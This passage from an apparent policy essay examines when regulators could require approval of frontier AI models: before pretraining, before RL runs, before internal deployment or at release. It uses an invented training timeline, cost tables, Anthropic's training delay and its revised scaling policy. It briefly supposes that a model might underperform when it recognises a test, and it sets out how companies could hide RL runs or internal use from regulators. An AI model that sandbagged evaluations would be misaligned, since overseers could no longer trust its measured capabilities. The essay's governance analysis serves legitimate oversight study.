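Access for selected partners is easier to classify. In all three states, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so giving access to a single outside customer counts as deployment. The laws exempt access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also exempts access mainly for "researching" it. Giving a red-teamer access to test the model is therefore not deployment. Giving access to a bank that uses the model to look for flaws in its own software probably is, even if the bank sends the developer a report each month. The Illinois exception covers research on the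 model itself, so it would not cover access for a drug company that uses the model in its own research.

A developer could still abuse the words "primary purpose" by signing up 200 companies as evaluators, asking each for a short questionnaire and letting them use the model for whatever they like. A regulator could limit this by capping the number of evaluators or asking what share of the model's output went into the evaluation. The definitions also leave open whether a developer's sister company is a third party. If it isn't, a developer in a large corporate group could give thousands of people at its sister companies access to the model before the law treated it as deployed.

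Giving business partners access to a model may fall outside the EU and Chinese rules. The EU AI Act applies when a company first supplies a model on the European market, even for free, so it would not cover a programme with only American partners. China's measures cover services to the public, which may not include a small group of business partners.

### One model counted three ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. A company develops one model over 40 weeks:

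- **Weeks 1–16:** pretraining, with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The finished base model scores 35 out of 100 on a hacking test.
- **Weeks 17–24:** a first RL run of 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations raises the score to 50.
- **Weeks 25–32:** a second RL run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> raises it to 58. Ten partner companies then get access.
- **Weeks 33–40:** a third RL run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> raises it to 72. The company then releases the model to the public.

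From week 17 onwards, staff receive a new checkpoint at the end of every week, 24 in all.

The regulator could choose one of three rules. A compute-based rule requires approval before pretraining, and again before any run that would bring the computation since the last approval above 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the pretraining total. A capability-based rule requires approval before staff or outsiders use a model that scores above 40, and again when a later version scores above 60. A use-based rule requires approval before staff, partners and the public first get access.

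| Rule | Reviews | When they happen | How to avoid them | How they could become too frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based | 3 | Before pretraining and before the second and third RL runs | Sell a distilled model, or describe several runs as one | RL grows while the limit stays the same |
| Capability-based | 2 | During the first and third RL runs | Test badly, or stop just below a level | Each new danger adds its own levels |
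| Use-based, one approval per group of users | 3 | Weeks 17, 32 and 40 | Call staff use research and call partners evaluators | Each new team or tool counts as a new use |
| Use-based, one approval per checkpoint | 26 | Every week, with extra reviews for partners and the public | As above, or give staff fewer checkpoints | It already is |

Under the compute-based rule, the first RL run needs no approval because it uses only half the allowance, even though it is the run in which the model first gets tools. The company could also reduce the three reviews to two by describing all its RL as a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The regulator could prevent this by pausing the run each time it used up the allowance, but if the company then used ten times as much compute for the last RL run, that run would use up the allowance 30 times in eight weeks, or about every two days. A distilled model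 trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need no approval.

The capability-based rule requires the fewest reviews and puts them where the model has changed most. But the ten partners receive a model that scores 58, two points below the next level, so nobody reviews it before it leaves the company. A slightly better test might have scored it 62. The company runs the tests and has little reason to improve them, and the model might underperform if it recognised the test. Scores also vary from week to week, so the rule should count only the first time a model passes a level. Otherwise, a model that hovered around 60 could trigger a new review every fortnight.

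The effect of the use-based rule depends on how many checkpoints an approval covers. If it covers every later checkpoint, the reviewer approves a model that scores below 40 in week 17, and by week 40 staff are using one that scores 72 under the same approval. If it covers only one, the reviewer has 24 checkpoints to approve for staff use alone. If each review took two weeks, every checkpoint would be two versions out of date before anyone could use it. The company would probably respond by giving staff a new checkpoint only every two months, and would then learn about each version's faults later.

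None of these rules meets all of California's criteria. Outsiders need data centre records to check computation and can't easily see internal use, and nobody can measure a capability before training.

Under current law, the same company would need no American approval at any point. California would require a public report by the time the partners got access, and another at general release if the company considered the final version substantially modified. The state would also receive perhaps one or two confidential summaries about internal use. The EU would get a notice early on. It would also get a report around week 40 if the company had signed the code and all its partners were outside Europe. China would require a filing if the company offered the model to the public there.

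A combined rule would work better than any of the three. The regulator could approve a family of checkpoints for one group of users, and require a new review if the model passed the next capability level or received much wider permissions. The example would then need six reviews in 40 weeks: one before the first RL run, three for the groups of users and two for the capability levels. The two in the first weeks of RL could share most of their evidence. The company could still game the tests or mislabel its users, but it would have to do both to avoid review altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-level approach avoids counting reviews, but it sets no fixed point at which a model has to wait for one.

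## Whether a regulator could refuse, and what delay costs

Supporters of early review argue that a regulator's threat to refuse is more believable before training, when the model is still a plan, than before release, when customers and investors are waiting for a finished product. Justice Douglas made the same argument about half-built reactors in 1961, and Shoreham showed how much money a late refusal can waste.

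Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A regulator that blocked its new releases for six months would delay the kind of product that earns most of its revenue, although many customers would keep using older models. Refusing a training run has no immediate effect on sales.

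Refusing a model before training instead of at release saves the company only the cost of the training run. Suppose the run costs $1 billion and the company expects the finished model to earn $10 billion. A refusal before training costs it $9 billion in expected profit, and a refusal at release costs it $10 billion because it has already paid for the run. A company with a promising model will therefore fight an early refusal almost as hard as a late one.

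The company may also have committed much of the money before the regulator sees the plan. Since late 2025 Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a regulator refused a run, the company would still have to pay for the chips and find another use for them.

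The main objection to early refusal is that before pretraining, a regulator has only forecasts and an inspection of the data centre, and a company can dispute a forecast in court for months. At release, the regulator can point to what the model did, as OpenAI's managers could when they scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. An early refusal is therefore most credible when it is based on something an inspector can already see, such as weak protection of the weights.

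### An invented comparison

How much an early refusal saves depends on the cost of a training run, which developers rarely publish. In its prospectus, Anthropic put the cost of training a frontier model at "many millions of dollars", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In January 2025 Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*). *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million and projected $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's total spending on computing was $7.3 billion in 2025 and higher still in the first half of 2026, but those figures include the cost of serving customers.

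Suppose companies plan 100 training runs at $1 billion each, and ten of them would produce a model that the regulator refuses at release. Each refusal wastes the whole cost of the run, so without an early review the companies lose $10 billion.

Now add a review before training:

- It costs $20 million per run and takes place while the company is still preparing, so it causes no delay.
- It stops three of the ten bad runs and misses the other seven.
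- It wrongly stops five of the 90 good runs. The companies correct the reviewer's mistake and start six weeks late, at a cost of $400 million each.

The $400 million is a rough guess based on Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 billion a week, so if starting late cost the company 5 per cent of its revenue for six weeks, it would lose about $390 million.

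The reviews cost $2 billion, the seven missed runs $7 billion and the five wrongly delayed runs $2 billion. The total is $11 billion, so the early review leaves everyone $1 billion worse off. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Loss without early review | Loss with early review | Effect of early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10bn | $11bn | Costs $1bn |
| The review stops five of the ten bad runs | $10bn | $9bn | Saves $1bn |
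| A run costs $2bn | $20bn | $18bn | Saves $2bn |
| The regulator would refuse 20 models at release, and the review stops six of those runs | $20bn | $18bn | Saves $2bn |
| A refusal at release wastes only $300m | $3bn | $6.1bn | Costs $3.1bn |
| The review delays all 90 good runs by six weeks | $10bn | $45bn | Costs $35bn |
| One of the ten bad runs does $5bn of harm before release | $15bn | $14.5bn | Saves $0.5bn |

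Delay matters most, because a review that held up every run for six weeks would cost far more than it saved, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. An early review therefore needs to overlap with the company's preparations, which is practical for a security inspection but harder for tests that need the finished model.

A late refusal may waste only part of a model's training. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to reuse its base model. If such reuse is typical, saving money is a weak reason for a review before pretraining.

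The better reason for an early review, shown in the last row, is that it can also prevent harm before release. This can make it worth having even though it loses money on the other items. In this example, it pays for itself if the expected harm before release exceeds about $3.3 billion per 100 runs, but nobody has good data on how large that harm is.

The example also assumes that the regulator refuses all ten bad models at release. If it approves five of them under pressure, only one or two of the three bad runs that early review stops would have ended in a refusal. Early review then saves companies less money, but it also stops one or two unsafe models that the regulator would have allowed onto the market. The less willing a regulator is to refuse at release, the more the case for early review depends on safety rather than cost.

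### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage that a review before training would hold up, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

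Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds that the company is replacing outside software with its own and, before training with major new algorithms, checking whether they can be monitored. A reviewer could inspect most of this work before pretraining began.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On his figures, the delay reduces the lead over China by between an eighth and a quarter if Chinese developers keep the same pace.

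Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to the blog Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October as a business risk, describing a delay of "more than a month". Something was probably postponed, according to the blog, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic could also let METR's embedded staff confirm the original schedule and record the actual start.

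The cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But it launched new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so customers had new products to buy. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes that day and index funds had to buy the shares.

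Holding back a finished model seems to have set its developer back more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Mythos delay was much longer, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that an early delay sets a developer back less.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

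In February 2026, nine months before the announcement, Anthropic dropped a stronger promise from a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

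Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when a review that could block a model would be most useful.

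Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than making a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

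Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The change therefore shows how the company expected competition to affect its promises, and the November delay shows that it could still wait alone for a few weeks. But it would not promise to wait for as long as safety required. A regulator's refusal can last that long and bind every developer in the country. Anthropic concluded that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

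Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because under the old policy this would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The same problem would arise with a legal gate if the regulator relied on developers' own capability tests.

### Staff, access and detection

To refuse with confidence, a regulator needs staff who can find flaws in a safety case that the developer's experts missed. It need not have many. If five companies each needed six reviews in 40 weeks, and each review took eight specialists four weeks, the work would total 960 person-weeks, or 24 full-time staff. Recruiting them is difficult because they could all work at an AI company instead. Anthropic is moving about four times that many people to safety work in a single reorganisation.

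Giving a regulator more time to review a model is a poor substitute for giving it more staff. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the limit to 180 days. A drug may sell for decades, but a 180-day review would take up a large part of a frontier model's commercial life.

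*Certified Safe* would give the regulator full access to a trained model, including its weights, so that officials could repeat any experiment the developer had run. They would repeat a sample without telling the company which experiments they chose, add private tests of their own and inspect the sites where training took place. Access to the weights would make officials a target for thieves, so the regulator would need strict security. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid making another copy of the weights.

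| Gate | Main expertise | Access | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Computer security, data centres | Sites, network plans, chip contracts | Chip and power use that the company can't explain |
| Before an RL run | Attacks on sandboxes, training methods | Tasks, graders, the latest checkpoint | Job records, embedded evaluators |
| Before internal deployment | Alignment, monitoring | Weights, permissions, activity logs | Job records, whistleblowers |
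| Before public release | Misuse, attacks on safeguards | The finished product and its filters | The product is on sale |

A large pretraining run is the easiest secret activity to detect because it occupies so many chips. A regulator could test whether chips are busy, as Belfield proposes, or check billing records. For example, Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, and a regulator could ask those suppliers what it used. If a company owned all its data centres, no outside supplier would have such records.

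An RL run is easier to hide because much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. If a run took 5 per cent of a company's capacity, a supplier might not be able to tell it from a week of heavier customer use.

Evidence of unreported internal deployment would be mainly in the company's own records. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic set a goal of an "eyes on everything" system that collects logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. Since the company would control the logs, the regulator would also need informants. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to its own officers and board. A law requiring approval before deployment would also need to give staff a way to report to the regulator.

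Detection has little effect unless the penalty is large. If using a model six weeks early is worth $400 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, a fine has to exceed $2 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine is $1 million. A regulator with approval power can also refuse the company's next application.

### Developers in other countries

A national regulator can refuse a foreign company's product but can't enter its data centre. This weakens the case for review at every stage, especially before training and before internal deployment.

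A review before public release applies to anyone who wants to sell in the country. A large market gives foreign developers a reason to cooperate, although models with downloadable weights can still reach users without review. The regulator could also make approval before internal deployment a condition of later sale, but it would have to trust a foreign company's account of when its staff began using the model. A review before training has the same problem, and a foreign developer that never intended to sell in the country could ignore it. Oversight of companies depends on inspectors and embedded evaluators, whom a foreign government may not admit.

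How much a country loses by binding only its own developers depends on their lead. Amodei estimates that they are up to six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI research that puts the best open models only about four months behind closed ones. The two figures measure different things, since not all open models are Chinese and companies keep some of their best models private. If the lead is closer to four months, a six-week delay would use up about a third of it, and a six-week delay at each of three reviews would use up all of it. The delays would accumulate if each new model had to wait for the one before.

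thezvi thinks the objection is overstated. In his view the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly in the ability to push the frontier forward instead of catching up. Matching a model that already exists is easier than building the first one, so Chinese developers might also slow down if the leaders did. That is plausible, but no country has tried it.

A gate that improves security may even increase a company's expected lead. Suppose a company is 39 weeks ahead of a foreign rival, and the rival has a 30 per cent chance of stealing its next model and catching up at once. The company's expected lead is about 27 weeks. If it takes six weeks to improve security and cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, its lead without a theft falls to 33 weeks, but its expected lead rises to about 30. A small enough improvement in security would not make up for the delay. This supports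 a security review before pretraining, but not a long review of how the model might behave.

Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. The controls can slow foreign training, but they aren't a way to check whether it is safe. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents after they happen, but it gives neither side a say over the other's models. Anthropic would like countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that they don't compete to be the most lenient. Shared standards would be easiest to apply at release, when each government can test the same product. To apply them before training or internal deployment, countries would have to let foreign inspectors see their most valuable computers or take each other's word.
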